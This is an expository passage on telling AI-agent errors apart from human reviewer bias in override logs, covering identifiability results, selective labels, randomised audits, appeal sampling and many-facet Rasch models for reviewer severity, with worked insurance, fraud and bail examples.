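The two logs can match on every claim, not just in their totals, because the agent's errors could be exactly the claims that B overrode. A company that wrongly blames the agent will train it on B's 270 mistaken overrides, while one that wrongly blames B will keep an agent that fails on a third of small-clinic claims and retrain the only reviewer who caught the errors.

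The company could give both reviewers the same 1,000 claims. Suppose B overrides the 98 decisions that A overrides, plus another 252. This shows that the reviewers differ, since B did not receive worse claims. But the 252 disputed decisions could all be correct ones that B wrongly overrode, or all be errors that A missed.

*BA-DPO* (Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi, 2026) proves a general version of this result for preference data. In its model, each reviewer adds a personal bonus or penalty to the score of any answer with a certain attribute, then chooses according to the Bradley–Terry formula. If shared comparisons link all the reviewers, directly or through others, the data determine the gap between any two reviewers' biases but not the average bias. At the insurer, the attribute might be that a decision refuses a small clinic. B's bias could be 2 points and A's zero, or B's could be zero and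 A's −2, with refusals deserving 2 points more than the company thought. Every choice has the same probability in both cases. Ferrara and colleagues call fixing the overall level "a normative decision".

A longer log would not help. *Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026) gives a short proof that applies directly to the insurer. Suppose a method uses the log to decide whether B is biased or the agent is faulty, and picks B with probability q. The log looks the same under both explanations, so q is the same too. If B is biased, the method is wrong with probability 1 − q, and if the agent is faulty, it is wrong with probability q. The two probabilities add up to 1, so in the worst case the method is wrong at least half the time. A company with good reason to trust its agent may sensibly assume that B is biased, but that reason has to come from outside the log.

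A person's choices over time can be just as ambiguous. Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, model a user who repeatedly picks from several options and comes to favour whatever seems to work. A biased user perceives a real success as a success with probability u, and mistakes a failure for a success with probability v. An option that succeeds with probability μ then appears to succeed with probability

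ν = uμ + v(1 − μ)

If u is 0.9 and v is 0.3, an option that works half the time appears to a biased user to work 60% of the time. An accurate user whose option really works 60% of the time would behave exactly the same way. In simulations, classifiers given up to 800 choices per user did no better than chance at telling biased users from accurate ones.

An observer who can intervene may do better. If the bias is confirmation bias, which grows with the user's confidence, the observer can make the user's favoured option fail repeatedly. Biased users keep choosing it after accurate users have given up. In the simulations, sixteen forced failures in a row distinguished the two types about 95% of the time. However, the test can fail for a bias that doesn't depend on beliefs, and Biechy and colleagues say nobody should fabricate outcomes for real users. For reviewers, a planted test case with a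 known answer is a more acceptable intervention.

### Goals, biases and simple explanations

Knowing what B was trying to achieve would help to explain the overrides, but behaviour alone does not reveal that either. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, split a person into a goal R and a *planner* p, which turns the goal into behaviour π. The planner contains all of the person's skills, habits and biases. An observer who knows π completely, including what B would do with every possible claim, still has to find p and R such that

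p(R) = π

Armstrong and Mindermann prove that for any behaviour and any goal, some planner turns that goal into that behaviour. They prove it in one line, by choosing a planner that produces that behaviour whatever the goal is. Everything B does fits each of four explanations. B might want accurate decisions and be good at making them, or want accurate decisions but distrust small clinics. B might also want to harm small clinics and do so competently, or want as many wrong decisions as possible and be bad at getting them.

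When several explanations fit equally well, scientists often prefer the simplest, a principle known as Occam's razor. One formal measure of simplicity is the length of the shortest computer program that produces the explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann argue in two steps that Occam's razor doesn't solve the problem.

The first step is to show that some absurd explanations are about as short as any explanation can be. The shortest program that reproduces B's behaviour needs only a few extra lines to become the explanation that B has no goals and follows this behaviour blindly, or the explanation that B is perfectly rational and wants only to do exactly what B does. Any other explanation must also reproduce the behaviour, so none can be much shorter than these.

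A sensible explanation can be altered in a similar way, by reversing the goal and also reversing the planner so that it pursues the opposite of whatever goal it receives. The two reversals cancel out, so the behaviour stays the same. A well-meaning reviewer with a few biases is now described as a malicious reviewer who nearly always fails to do harm, and the program is only slightly longer.

The second step is that a sensible explanation is probably longer than the absurd ones, because it has to specify which of B's habits are biases and how strong they are. Armstrong and Mindermann offer this as a conjecture, and it is the weaker part of their argument. An account of someone's real goals and biases could be very complicated and still be the shortest way to reproduce their behaviour, just as the laws of physics may be the shortest way to reproduce many astronomical observations. But the reversal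 trick does not depend on the conjecture, because even if the sensible explanation is the shortest, simplicity gives little reason to prefer it to its exact opposite.

### Assumptions that break the tie

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions beyond simplicity, because they judge one another's motives every day and often agree. The modest assumption that people are usually fairly good at getting what they want is enough to rule out the malicious but incompetent reviewer.

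*On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) tested this assumption on 12 kinds of simulated characters moving around a grid, some of them short-sighted or overconfident. The researchers trained a neural network to infer each character's goals and way of planning from 8,000 examples of its behaviour. When the network started from a near-rational model of the character, an agent pursuing the inferred goals earned on average 86% of the maximum reward, compared with 3% without that starting point.

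In another version, the researchers revealed the character's goals in 7,000 of the examples, so that the network could learn how the character planned and apply this to the other 1,000. The agent then earned 90%, compared with 80% when the network was trained to assume that every character was rational apart from random noise. The learned planners were imprecise, though. For a perfectly rational character, they earned about 87%, while an exact planner earned 98%. The insurer could similarly study how B errs on claims with trusted labels, but this works only if B errs in the same way on other claims.

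Chan, Critch and Dragan, in *Human irrationality* (2021), found that assuming the wrong kind of irrationality damaged the inference far more than the irrationality itself did. In one example, a short-sighted person heads for a small reward nearby because they cannot see a larger one further away. An observer who assumes the person can see both concludes that the small reward must be nearly as good as the larger one.

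Researchers disagree about how accurate a model of human behaviour has to be. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, find that very mild errors in the model can lead to very large errors in the inferred goals. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, agree that this can happen, but they find arbitrarily large errors only when they construct worst-case human behaviour. Under a condition that rules out such cases, they prove that the expected error in the inferred goals is at most a fixed multiple of the error in the model. This result should encourage anyone trying to improve such models, but it doesn't help the insurer, because the proof assumes that a correct model would identify a single goal, and the insurer's log fits more than one explanation.

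New reviewers complicate this further, because their behaviour changes as they learn the job. Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) prove in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* that in some settings an observer can infer the goals of a person who is still learning, and that in others no such guarantee is possible.

### Disagreement that is not bias

B may also have a good reason to disagree with the agent, such as private information. If B calls clinics and learns that some treatments never took place, the overrides are right. Rambachan (2024), in *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data*, gives conditions under which a statistical test can detect systematic mistakes by doctors, judges and managers, even though researchers don't directly observe what these people know or want. Xu and Dean (2023), in *Decision-aid or Controller?*, report that an earlier version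 of Rambachan's work found that at least 20% of New York City judges made such mistakes.

Xu and Dean also prove that an algorithm can often infer a judge's decision rule from past cases. It can compare two people who look the same to the judge but received different recommendations, and measure how much the judge's decisions differ. However, the proof assumes that the algorithm has access to the ideal decision and that the judge has no private information, and the insurer can't assume either.

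Reviewers may also read the same policy differently. Suppose the policy covers "necessary" physiotherapy. Reviewer A accepts any treatment that a doctor ordered, while B also wants proof that cheaper treatments failed. In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) describe the same problem in ratings of AI answers, where "helpful" may mean informative to one person and emotionally supportive to another. Asking the same person twice will not reveal the difference, because people can apply their own reading consistently. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest interviewing raters about how they understand the criterion, or testing statistically whether a question works differently for different groups. The remedy is to rewrite the criterion, which for the insurer means defining "necessary".

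Finally, reviewers may agree on the facts and the policy but have different values. Suppose a wrongful refusal does harm H and a wrongful payment costs C. Refusing is then the better choice when the chance that the claim is invalid exceeds

H / (H + C)

If reviewer A thinks wrongly refusing a claim is four times as bad as wrongly paying one, A should refuse only when the chance that the claim is invalid is above 80%. If reviewer B thinks the two errors are equally bad, B should refuse whenever that chance is above 50%. A will therefore pay a claim with a 60% chance of being invalid, and B will refuse it. If small clinics tend to send incomplete paperwork, more of their claims will fall between 50% and 80%, and B will look prejudiced against them despite applying the same rule to everyone.

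### Choosing a standard

Whether B's refusals of these uncertain claims are biased depends on the standard the review is meant to serve. If the insurer counts a wrongful refusal as four times as bad as a wrongful payment, B is making systematic mistakes. If it counts them as equally bad, A is the one making systematic mistakes. The override record cannot settle this, because it shows what the reviewers did, not what they should have done. Armstrong and Mindermann compare their result to the philosopher David Hume's argument that facts alone cannot establish what ought to be.

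The law and the insurance contract will set part of the standard, and the company has to decide the rest. It should do this before comparing reviewers, or it may be tempted to choose whichever standard makes its agent look best.

When a question has no single right answer, how to handle disagreement between reviewers depends on who the decision affects. A writing assistant can adapt to each user's taste, but an insurer has to choose one rule, even if neither reviewer was mistaken. Otherwise, two customers with identical claims would get different decisions depending on who reviewed them. The insurer can record the rule as a policy choice without labelling the reviewer whose view it rejected as biased. If several decisions are acceptable, the insurer can count only those outside the acceptable range as errors.

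For contested judgements, such as how harmful a request to an AI system is, a developer can keep the full range of opinions instead of only the majority verdict. It also matters whose opinions are included. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the less consistent raters from a set of harm ratings, the majority verdict changed on 18.6% of the requests. The consistent raters saw more harm, but the researchers did not test whether removing the others would improve a reward model.

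### What other evidence can add

A small amount of outside evidence can distinguish bias from error, even though a longer log cannot. On the 252 claims that A and B dispute, the agent is always right if B is biased and always wrong if the agent is faulty. A specialist could therefore decide between these two explanations by finding the right answer to a handful of those claims. At a real company, the agent would probably be right on some disputed claims and wrong on others, so the specialist would need to check more of them, chosen at random.

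| Evidence | What it could show the insurer | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Later outcomes | Whether refused claims succeed on appeal or paid ones turn out to be fraudulent | What happened in cases that nobody appealed or investigated |
| Trusted labels | Who was right on the checked claims | Whether the specialists share a reviewer's bias |
| Repeated judgements | Whether a reviewer decides the same claim the same way twice | Whether a consistent reviewer is right |
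| Random assignment of claims | Whether reviewers differ when they get a similar mix of claims | Which reviewer is right |
| Stated reasons | Private information or a different reading of the policy | Whether the stated reason was the real one |

Repeated judgements can also show that a reviewer has no settled opinion. In one dataset that Ghafouri and colleagues examined, the same person rated an identical exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions.

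If the evidence shows that B is biased, the company still needs to know why. B may dislike small clinics or may wrongly believe that they often overcharge. Bohren, Haggag and colleagues (2025) report in *Inaccurate Statistical Discrimination* that fewer than 7% of empirical studies of discrimination consider inaccurate beliefs. They show that researchers can, as a result, mistake a false belief for a dislike. They examine three ways to distinguish the two: varying how much information people receive, asking what they believe, and giving them accurate information. The insurer could ask B how often small clinics overcharge, then show B the true figure. If B's overrides then fell, a false belief was probably part of the cause, and showing other reviewers the same figure could help correct it in them too.

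## What can later outcomes settle when only some are seen?

Suppose an AI agent approves a card payment and a reviewer blocks it. The company never learns whether the override was right, because the cardholder has no charge to dispute if the payment was fraudulent, and the customer shops elsewhere if it was legitimate. This is called the selective labels problem. It also arose in the bail study, where no one could observe how the jailed defendants would have behaved if released.

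When the agent blocks a payment and the reviewer releases it, the company can wait to see whether anyone disputes the charge. It can't do this when the reviewer blocks a payment that the agent would have released. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) describes the same imbalance at a small-loans company. The repayment record showed who was right when an officer approved a loan that the AI would have refused, but there was no record when the officer refused a loan that the AI would have approved. A company that checks only the overrides it can follow up will find out when its reviewers are too lenient but not when they are too strict.

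### What a system learns from the cases it sees

Let X stand for the recorded facts about a payment, let Y be 1 if the payment is fraudulent, and let D be 1 if the reviewer lets it through. The company wants to know

P(Y = 1 | X)

which is the chance of fraud among all payments with those facts. But as De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018) point out in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, a model trained on observed outcomes instead estimates

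P(Y = 1 | X, D = 1)

which is the chance of fraud among the payments that a human let through.

The fraud rate among approved payments can differ greatly from the rate among all payments if reviewers have private information. Suppose 1,000 payments look identical in the company's data, but the reviewer phones the customers and finds 200 of them evasive. Half of those 200 payments are fraudulent, compared with 5% of the other 800. The reviewer blocks the 200, so the company sees a fraud rate of 5%, although the rate among all 1,000 is 14%. An agent that learned the 5% figure and then worked without the reviewer would let through almost three times as much fraud as it predicted.

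If the reviewer had blocked 200 payments at random, both rates would be 14%. A different problem arises if reviewers block every payment of a certain kind, because the model then has no outcomes for that kind and has to extrapolate from other payments. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) deals with both problems. It obtains an exact measure of an algorithm's performance only by assuming that unrecorded information doesn't distort which outcomes are visible and that every kind of case has some chance of being seen. If the decision maker may have private information, it obtains only a range.

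A company can work out such a range by running a new agent on old cases. Suppose the agent would approve 9,200 past payments. Reviewers approved 8,800 of these, of which 88 proved fraudulent, and blocked the other 400. If all 400 were sound, the agent's approvals would include 88 frauds (1.0%), and if all were fraudulent, 488 (5.3%). The range is wide because of the cases that reviewers blocked and the agent would approve, as D'Amour explains. *Hidden Tails* (2026) shows how to rank missing outcomes by how much each would narrow such a range per unit of cost.

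Software that blocks cases creates the same problem for the models that replace it. In *Counterfactual Evaluation of Machine Learning Models*, Manapat describes how the payments company Stripe trained a fraud model, deployed it, and trained another a year later by the same method. The second model performed much worse. The first model had been blocking payments all year, so the second learned only from the payments the first had let through. Manapat doubts that fraudsters' new tactics explain such a large drop.

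AI agents' choices can also limit which outcomes they see. *Does Scaling Toward AGI Depend on What System-1 Lets System-2 Execute?* (2026) considers a fast filter that decides which actions an agent carries out. If the filter underrates an action and blocks it, the agent never tries it, so no outcome corrects the mistake. Choosing at random among the actions that pass the filter doesn't help, so the paper proposes giving every candidate action some minimum chance of execution. Similarly, if a reviewer always rejects the same kind of action, no outcomes can show whether those rejections were mistaken.

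### Using experts' agreement as a label

When experts nearly always refuse a certain kind of case, few of its outcomes are ever seen, but the experts' agreement may itself indicate the right decision. In New Hampshire, for example, people arrested for murder may be ineligible for release before trial. A model trained only on released defendants may have no such cases in its training data and could rate them as low-risk. De-Arteaga and colleagues proposed in 2018 using the experts' decision as the label where experts consistently refuse, and the observed outcome elsewhere.

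Most organisations have only one expert's decision on each case, so they cannot measure agreement directly. In *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support*, De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues (2021) estimate it by training a model to predict the experts' decisions from the recorded facts, then looking for cases where the model gives one decision a probability of at least 95%. If cases are assigned to experts at random, nearly all the experts would make the predicted decision in these cases. Private information can't matter much in them, because the recorded facts already predict the decision.

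But chance rarely determines who gets a case. If one hotline worker takes all the night calls and dismisses every one, the model will be confident about night calls because of a single person's habit. De-Arteaga and colleagues therefore calculate how each prediction would change if training gave slightly more weight to one expert's decisions. They keep a case if the influence on its prediction is spread across many experts and mostly points the same way, or if no expert has a noticeable influence. The label for training is then

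label = D if the experts would nearly all agree, and Y otherwise

The researchers tested these combined labels on emergency-room records with 20 simulated experts. Patients needed priority if they would be admitted to hospital, were in severe pain or were over 65, but the recorded outcome showed only admission. The experts judged most patients well but did badly with younger, pain-free patients who would need admission. A model trained on the combined labels ranked a patient who needed priority above one who didn't 86% of the time. Training on outcomes alone gave 80%, and training on the experts' decisions alone gave 55% at best. Every outcome was visible in the main simulations, so the improvement came from a fuller definition of need, not from filling in missing outcomes.

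The researchers also simulated experts with a bias against women.

| Simulated bias | Correct rankings with combined labels | Correct rankings with outcomes alone |
|---|---|---|
| Half of the experts refuse priority to all women | 82% | 80% |
| All experts refuse it to 80% of the women who need it | 81% | 80% |
| One expert sees 95% of the women and refuses them all | 80% | 80% |
| All experts refuse it to all women | 60% | 80% |

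The method withstands a strong bias, but not one that every reviewer shares. At the hypothetical insurer, if all the small-clinic claims deserve payment, reviewers A and B together pay 84% of them. This is below 95%, so the method would discard the reviewers' decisions on these claims and use outcomes where they were available. If every reviewer routinely refused small-clinic claims, the method would teach the agent to refuse them too.

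De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest looking for a shared prejudice by checking how much the combined labels change the share of each group that the model selects. When all the simulated experts refused all women, the gap between women's and men's selection rates moved 59 percentage points against women, compared with 10 to 21 points under the milder biases. A large shift is a reason to investigate, but it could also mean that the combined labels are correcting a bias in the recorded outcomes.

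The researchers then used 46,544 calls made to the Allegheny child-welfare hotline before it had a risk tool. The recorded outcome was whether a child was removed from home within two years. A model trained only on removals gave low priority to many cases in which investigators later confirmed the allegation or offered the family services. A model trained on combined labels ranked more of these cases higher and predicted removals about as well. The share of calls involving a Black child among the top-ranked quarter hardly changed (50%, compared with 49%).

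This is useful evidence that experts notice risks that a narrow outcome doesn't capture. It is weaker evidence about missing outcomes, because the researchers could check only the calls that staff had chosen to investigate. In the 2018 study of the same hotline, staff consistently dismissed very few kinds of call, so the combined labels made little difference. Agency staff also decide whether to confirm an allegation or offer services, so a prejudice shared across the agency could make the model look better on both outcomes.

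### A test for mistakes that motives cannot explain

Rambachan's test, published in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics*, checks whether any combination of aims and private information could make a judge's decisions sensible. It uses an upper limit on what the missing outcomes could have been, without filling them in.

The test assumes that the judge weighs the error of jailing someone who would have come to court against the error of releasing someone who doesn't. It allows the judge to give these errors any weights and to know things that the records don't show. But the researcher has to specify which recorded facts can change the weights, such as the defendant's race and age. The test assumes that every other recorded fact, such as a history of missed court dates, affects only the judge's prediction of risk. The researcher also needs an upper limit on how many of the jailed defendants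 would have missed court if released.

Among defendants of the same race and age, a judge with accurate predictions releases people below some level of risk and jails people above it. This remains true when the judge has private information, because the judge uses it to estimate the risk. So no set of released defendants should have a higher rate of missed court dates than the jailed defendants could possibly have had. If R(x) is the rate among released defendants with recorded facts x, and U(x) is the upper limit for jailed defendants with those facts, the decisions pass if

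highest R(x) ≤ lowest U(x)

Random assignment of judges makes it possible to put an upper limit on how many jailed defendants would have missed court. Suppose lenient judges release 95 of every 100 defendants who look low-risk on paper, and 5 of those released miss court. If all 100 were released, at most 10 would miss court, counting all 5 who were jailed. A strict judge who gets similar defendants releases 60 of every 100, and 3 miss court. At most 7 of the 40 whom this judge jailed, or 17.5%, would have missed court. Suppose the same judge also releases some defendants of the same race and age who look high-risk, and 30% of them miss court. The judge is then releasing people with a 30% risk while jailing people whose risk is at most 17.5%, and no aim or private information that the test allows can explain that.

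The test has no power without both restrictions. Rambachan proves that if every recorded fact may change the judge's weights, or if the missing outcomes could take any value, some combination of aims and private information can explain essentially any pattern of decisions. Armstrong and Mindermann described this difficulty, and the restrictions are one way to supply the assumptions they called for.

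Rambachan applied the test to the 25 judges in New York City who heard the most cases between November 2008 and November 2013, each with at least 5,000. A model trained on other judges' cases sorted defendants into ten levels of predicted risk. When the weights could vary with the defendant's race and age, 12 of the 25 judges failed. Correcting for the false alarms that come from running many tests reduced this to 5 judges, the reported 20%. When the weights could vary with race and the seriousness of the charge instead, the corrected figure was 8 judges, or 32%. These are minimum figures, since a judge can make systematic mistakes that the test cannot detect.

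The result also depends on which outcome is tested. Rambachan and Ludwig (2024), in *Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data*, report that at least 64% of the judges failed the test when the outcome was any misconduct (a missed court date or a new arrest). But New York asked judges to consider only the risk of a missed court date, so the 64% is based on a different standard. When the test let judges give separate weights to missed court dates, nonviolent crime and violent crime, the figure returned to 20%.

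The judges who failed the test reacted too little to differences in risk. Their clearest mistakes all involved defendants in the lowest or highest fifth of predicted risk, and most involved Black defendants. Rambachan estimated that letting an algorithm decide only these extreme cases would do at least as well as the judges, and by one cautious measure up to 20% better. Letting it decide every case could do up to 25% worse than the judges, depending on how society weighs jail against missed court dates. These estimates favour limiting human overrides where a test finds mistakes, rather than abolishing overrides altogether.

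Some judges may have failed the test for good reasons. Rambachan and Ludwig give the example of unrecorded family circumstances that make a defendant more likely to miss court but also make jail more harmful. A judge who considered both effects could appear to be making mistakes. The data also predate New York's 2019 bail reform.

A prejudiced judge can also pass the test. If the weights may depend on race, a judge who jails Black defendants at a lower level of risk than white ones can pass. If the insurer let a clinic's size change how reviewers weigh errors, reviewer B's severity towards small clinics could pass too. To rule that out, the insurer would first have to decide that a clinic's size should make no difference.

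Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2022) address the racial question more directly in *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions*. They also use the near-random assignment of New York's judges, but to estimate the average risk of misconduct among white and Black defendants, including those the judges jailed. They attribute two-thirds of the gap between the two groups' release rates to the unequal effect of the judges' decisions rather than to differences in risk.

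### Letting chance decide which outcomes to see

A company can randomly assign cases itself. D'Amour explains a result by Ben-Michael and colleagues about trials that randomly assign cases to people with or without AI advice. Suppose loan officers with the advice approve 700 of 1,000 applicants, of whom 637 repay, and officers without it approve 650 of another 1,000, of whom 585 repay. Because the assignment was random, each group contains about the same number of applicants who would repay. The officers with advice approved 52 more of them, so they wrongly refused about 52 fewer, even though nobody knows how many good applicants either group refused. The same design could show whether reviewing an agent's decisions improves on letting them stand, provided the agent actually decides some cases.

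A random audit reveals some of the missing outcomes. Manapat gives an example in which a fraud model blocks 100,000 of a million payments. The company releases 5% of the blocked payments at random, and 4,000 of the 5,000 released prove fraudulent. Each released payment represents 20 blocked ones, so the model blocked about 80,000 frauds. The model missed another 10,000 frauds, so it caught about 89% of all fraud. When the company trains its next model, it can likewise count each released payment 20 times.

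To audit a reviewer, the company would let some of the agent's decisions stand after the reviewer has overridden them. It might do so more often for small payments, where mistakes cost less. Each result then needs a weight of 1/p, where p is that payment's chance of release. If N is the number of payments the reviewer blocked, the estimated share that were fraudulent is

(1/N) × sum of Y/p over the released payments

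Suppose a reviewer blocks 5,000 payments that the agent had approved.

| Payment | Blocked | Chance of release | Released | Fraudulent | Weight | Estimated frauds among all blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under $50 | 4,000 | 10% | 400 | 40 | 10 | 400 |
| $50 to $200 | 1,000 | 5% | 50 | 30 | 20 | 600 |

An estimated 1,000 of the 5,000 blocked payments were frauds, so about 20% of the overrides were valid corrections. With this many releases, the margin of error is about 3.5 percentage points either way. Dividing the 70 frauds by the 450 released payments would give 15.6%, which is too low because the audit released small payments more often. The company can also see where the reviewer adds value, since 60% of the overrides on larger payments were correct, compared with 10% on smaller ones.

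The weights work only if the company knows each payment's chance of release and that chance is above zero. Software should therefore make the random draw after the reviewer has decided, and record the probability. If staff choose which payments to release, they will probably pick the ones that look safest. If the company never releases payments above $200, the audit provides no data on them. A very small chance of release can also make the estimate unreliable, because a single fraudulent payment with a 1% chance of release counts as 100 fraudulent payments and can dominate the result.

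Manapat suggests releasing more payments near the model's cut-off, where its predictions are least certain, and very few of the most suspicious ones. The company can set a monthly budget for the fraud it will accept, and a larger budget gives a more precise estimate. This is reasonable for small payments that the company can refund, but a hospital could not withhold treatment at random to find out whether its doctors were right. Such audits suit decisions whose mistakes do little harm and can be reversed, and customers should not bear the losses.

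### Outcomes that come late or carry bias

Disputes over card payments can take weeks or months to arrive. Manapat describes waiting 60 days before using payments for training or testing, because a recent fraudulent payment still looks like a legitimate one. Child-welfare researchers waited two years to see whether a child had been removed from home. By the time such results arrive, the reviewers may have changed and the company may have replaced the agent. The company can run the new agent on the old cases, but to find out how today's reviewers would decide those cases, it has to ask them to review them.

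Waiting for later outcomes doesn't help if the recorded outcomes are biased. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 released defendants in each of two neighbourhoods commit a new crime, but police catch half of them in the first and a quarter in the second. The rearrest rates will be 5% and 2.5%, so a judge who treats the two neighbourhoods equally will seem too lenient towards the first. Random audits can't correct this, because weighting the audited cases doesn't remove the bias in their recorded outcomes.

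*Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* challenges the common view that developers of risk models should use all the data they have. Adding each defendant's address, for example, would improve a model's predictions of rearrest but make it worse at identifying who commits crimes.

The same problem arises in medicine when a hospital uses the cost of care to measure need. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite research showing that Black patients in the United States often cost less to treat than equally ill white patients, so a model trained on cost may give priority to healthier white patients. A doctor who overrode such a model to help a sicker Black patient would appear to have made a mistake.

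A decision can also produce the outcome that seems to justify it. If a doctor expects a comatose patient not to recover and withdraws treatment, the patient's death appears to confirm the forecast. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) separates patients whose outcome is certain from those whose treatment left it uncertain. For the uncertain group, it compares predictions with experts' guesses about what would otherwise have happened. This is better than counting every death as a correct forecast, but the experts may share the first doctor's pessimism.

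*The path toward equal performance in medical machine learning* warns that purely observational data cannot show whether a difference between groups is real or comes from biased labels. Comparing several outcomes can sometimes help. The insurer may also find more fraud at small clinics only because it investigates more of their claims, just as extra reviews there produced extra overrides. Investigating randomly chosen claims would remove this difference in investigation rates.

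### Tests and appeals as outcomes for AI agents

For some of the work AI agents do, a company can see both outcomes. If a reviewer rewrites a coding agent's patch, the company can run the original and the rewrite through the same tests in an isolated copy of the software. It can then compare everything the tests measure, including for the version the reviewer rejected. If the original fails and the rewrite passes, the reviewer probably fixed a real error.

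If both versions pass, the override may still be a valid correction. The reviewer may have seen a security flaw that the tests don't cover, or known that the code would be hard to maintain. Such problems can take months to appear, and the rejected version will never have users to report them. The tests can also be biased in the same way as the reviewer, especially if the reviewer wrote them.

Appeals at the insurer provide outcomes only for refused claims, because a customer whose claim is paid has no reason to complain. Suppose reviewer B refuses 200 claims that the agent would have paid. Customers appeal 40 of the refusals, and a panel reverses 30. The 75% reversal rate applies only to the refusals that customers chose to appeal. If the panel reviewed all 200, it could reverse anywhere from 15% to 95% of them, depending on how it would judge the 160 that nobody appealed.

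The insurer can narrow that range by sending a random 40 of those 160 refusals to the panel. If the panel reverses 8 of the 40, that suggests it would reverse about 32 of the 160. Adding the 30 successful appeals gives 62, or 31% of B's refusals. The panel should not know which cases customers appealed, since it might treat an appeal as a sign of error. It should not see B's name either, or the size of the clinic unless the policy makes size relevant, because a panel that shares B's distrust of small clinics would uphold the refusals the insurer most needs to find.

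## What do repeated and overlapping reviews reveal?

A company can ask for a second review of any case, even one whose outcome it will never see. Comparing two reviewers' decisions may show that the first is unusually strict. The same reviewer, given the same case again, may decide it differently, which shows that the original decision was close to a guess. Overlapping reviews alone can't show which reviewer is right, because the insurer's log fitted two opposite explanations even when both reviewers saw the same claims. To find out who is right, a company needs cases whose answers it already knows.

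### Separating the agent from its reviewers

The simplest model of a review score is

score = q + s + e

where q is the agent's quality at the time, s is the reviewer's severity (negative for a strict reviewer) and e is noise, which includes how hard the case happened to be. The company wants to know q but sees only the total.

Suppose reviewer A gives the agent's letters an average score of 7 out of 10 in May. Reviewer B takes over in June and gives an average of 6. The agent may have become one point worse, or B may be one point stricter, and scoring more letters in the same way would not show which. Now suppose A also scores some of the June letters and gives them an average of 7.5. B is then 1.5 points stricter than A on the same month's work, and the agent has improved by half a point.

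Reviewers can also overlap indirectly. If A and B both review letters in one month, and B and C both do so in another, the company can compare A with C through B. It can't put two groups of reviewers on the same scale if nothing links them. The company also has to assign letters without regard to difficulty, since B will look strict if B gets the hardest ones.

Approving or overriding is a yes-or-no decision, so the model needs a different form. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, a 2026 paper on testing how well people use AI, sets out the standard choice, the many-facet Rasch model of 1989. For yes-or-no decisions, and in the notation above, it becomes

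log(chance of approval / chance of override) = q + s − d

where d is the difficulty of the case. Suppose B's severity is 1.5 units stricter than A's. On claims that A approves 90% of the time, B approves 67%. On closer claims that A approves half the time, B approves only 18%. The gap between their override rates therefore depends on which claims they see, even though B's severity is the same throughout.

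*Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026) points out that such models usually treat a reviewer's severity as constant across cases and throughout a session, but real reviewers are less uniform. To account for someone like reviewer B, who is harsh only on small-clinic claims, the hypothetical insurer would need a separate severity figure for each kind of claim and enough overlapping reviews of each kind to estimate it.

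### An improvement hidden by a new reviewer

Zhang and Esposito (2026), in *Reliability of AI Agents*, applied the basic model to Zara, an AI agent that conducts live job interviews by video for the recruitment firm micro1. Between March and August 2026, the firm's reviewers watched recordings of 2,611 interviews and scored them on nine kinds of fault, such as slow responses, frozen video and poor conversation structure. Reviewer A worked throughout. Reviewer B joined on 21 May and scored about half of each fortnightly batch from then on. (These are the study's own labels, and the two people have nothing to do with the insurer's reviewers.)

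On the same batches, B's scores averaged 0.79 standard deviations below A's on an index that combined the nine faults. The date of the batch explained only 1.4% of the variation in scores, while the date and the reviewer's identity together explained 16.2%.

B's arrival hid most of the agent's improvement between early May and early August. The raw average rose by only 0.13 standard deviations in that period, but by 0.48 after adjustment for who did the scoring. From March to August, the adjusted index rose by 0.53 standard deviations, while the raw scores showed almost no trend. A manager who relied on the raw average could have concluded that months of engineering work had not improved the agent.

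The adjustment assumes that B's severity stayed the same. The gap between the reviewers varied from 0.53 to 0.90 standard deviations, but B was stricter in all nine shared batches. Reviewer A's scores alone, which need no adjustment, also improved, and slightly faster.

How much more severely B scored than A depended on the type of fault. B scored 1.40 standard deviations lower on response delays but only 0.13 lower on conversation structure. The two largely agreed about events such as frozen video, and differed more on matters of degree, such as how long a pause is too long. But B was more lenient on the most serious problems, flagging critical failures in 2.0% of interviews compared with A's 5.0%, a difference that was 2.2 percentage points within shared batches. Raising all of B's scores by the same amount would therefore correct some and distort others, and could lead engineers to work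 on the wrong fault.

If both reviewers had gradually become more lenient, the adjusted scores would have risen without any improvement in the agent. Overlapping reviews cannot detect this shared drift, because the gap between the reviewers would stay the same. The interviews may also have changed, since the share of them for software jobs rose from 17% to 27% between March and May.

Zhang and Esposito therefore looked for evidence that did not depend on the reviewers. From May to September, support tickets about interviews fell by about 10% a month relative to tickets about technical issues. This suggests that the agent improved, although candidates may also have become less inclined to complain. The study is a preliminary working paper about one agent and, in effect, two reviewers. It shows that reviewer severity can hide a real improvement, but not how often this happens.

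### Estimating each reviewer's errors

A severity figure shows how strict a reviewer is but not which mistakes they make. In 1979, Dawid and Skene proposed a method for estimating both the true answers and each person's errors when several people judge the same cases. *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019) describes the method as widely used for combining labels from many people, and notes that they developed it to work out patients' true responses from recorded answers.

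Each reviewer has an error table (often called a confusion matrix), which gives the chance of each decision for each true answer. For an insurance reviewer, one row covers claims that the insurer ought to pay and the other covers claims that it ought to refuse. Nobody knows the true answers or the tables at the start, so the method guesses the tables and then alternates between two steps. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) gives the formulas. The first step estimates the true answer to each claim:

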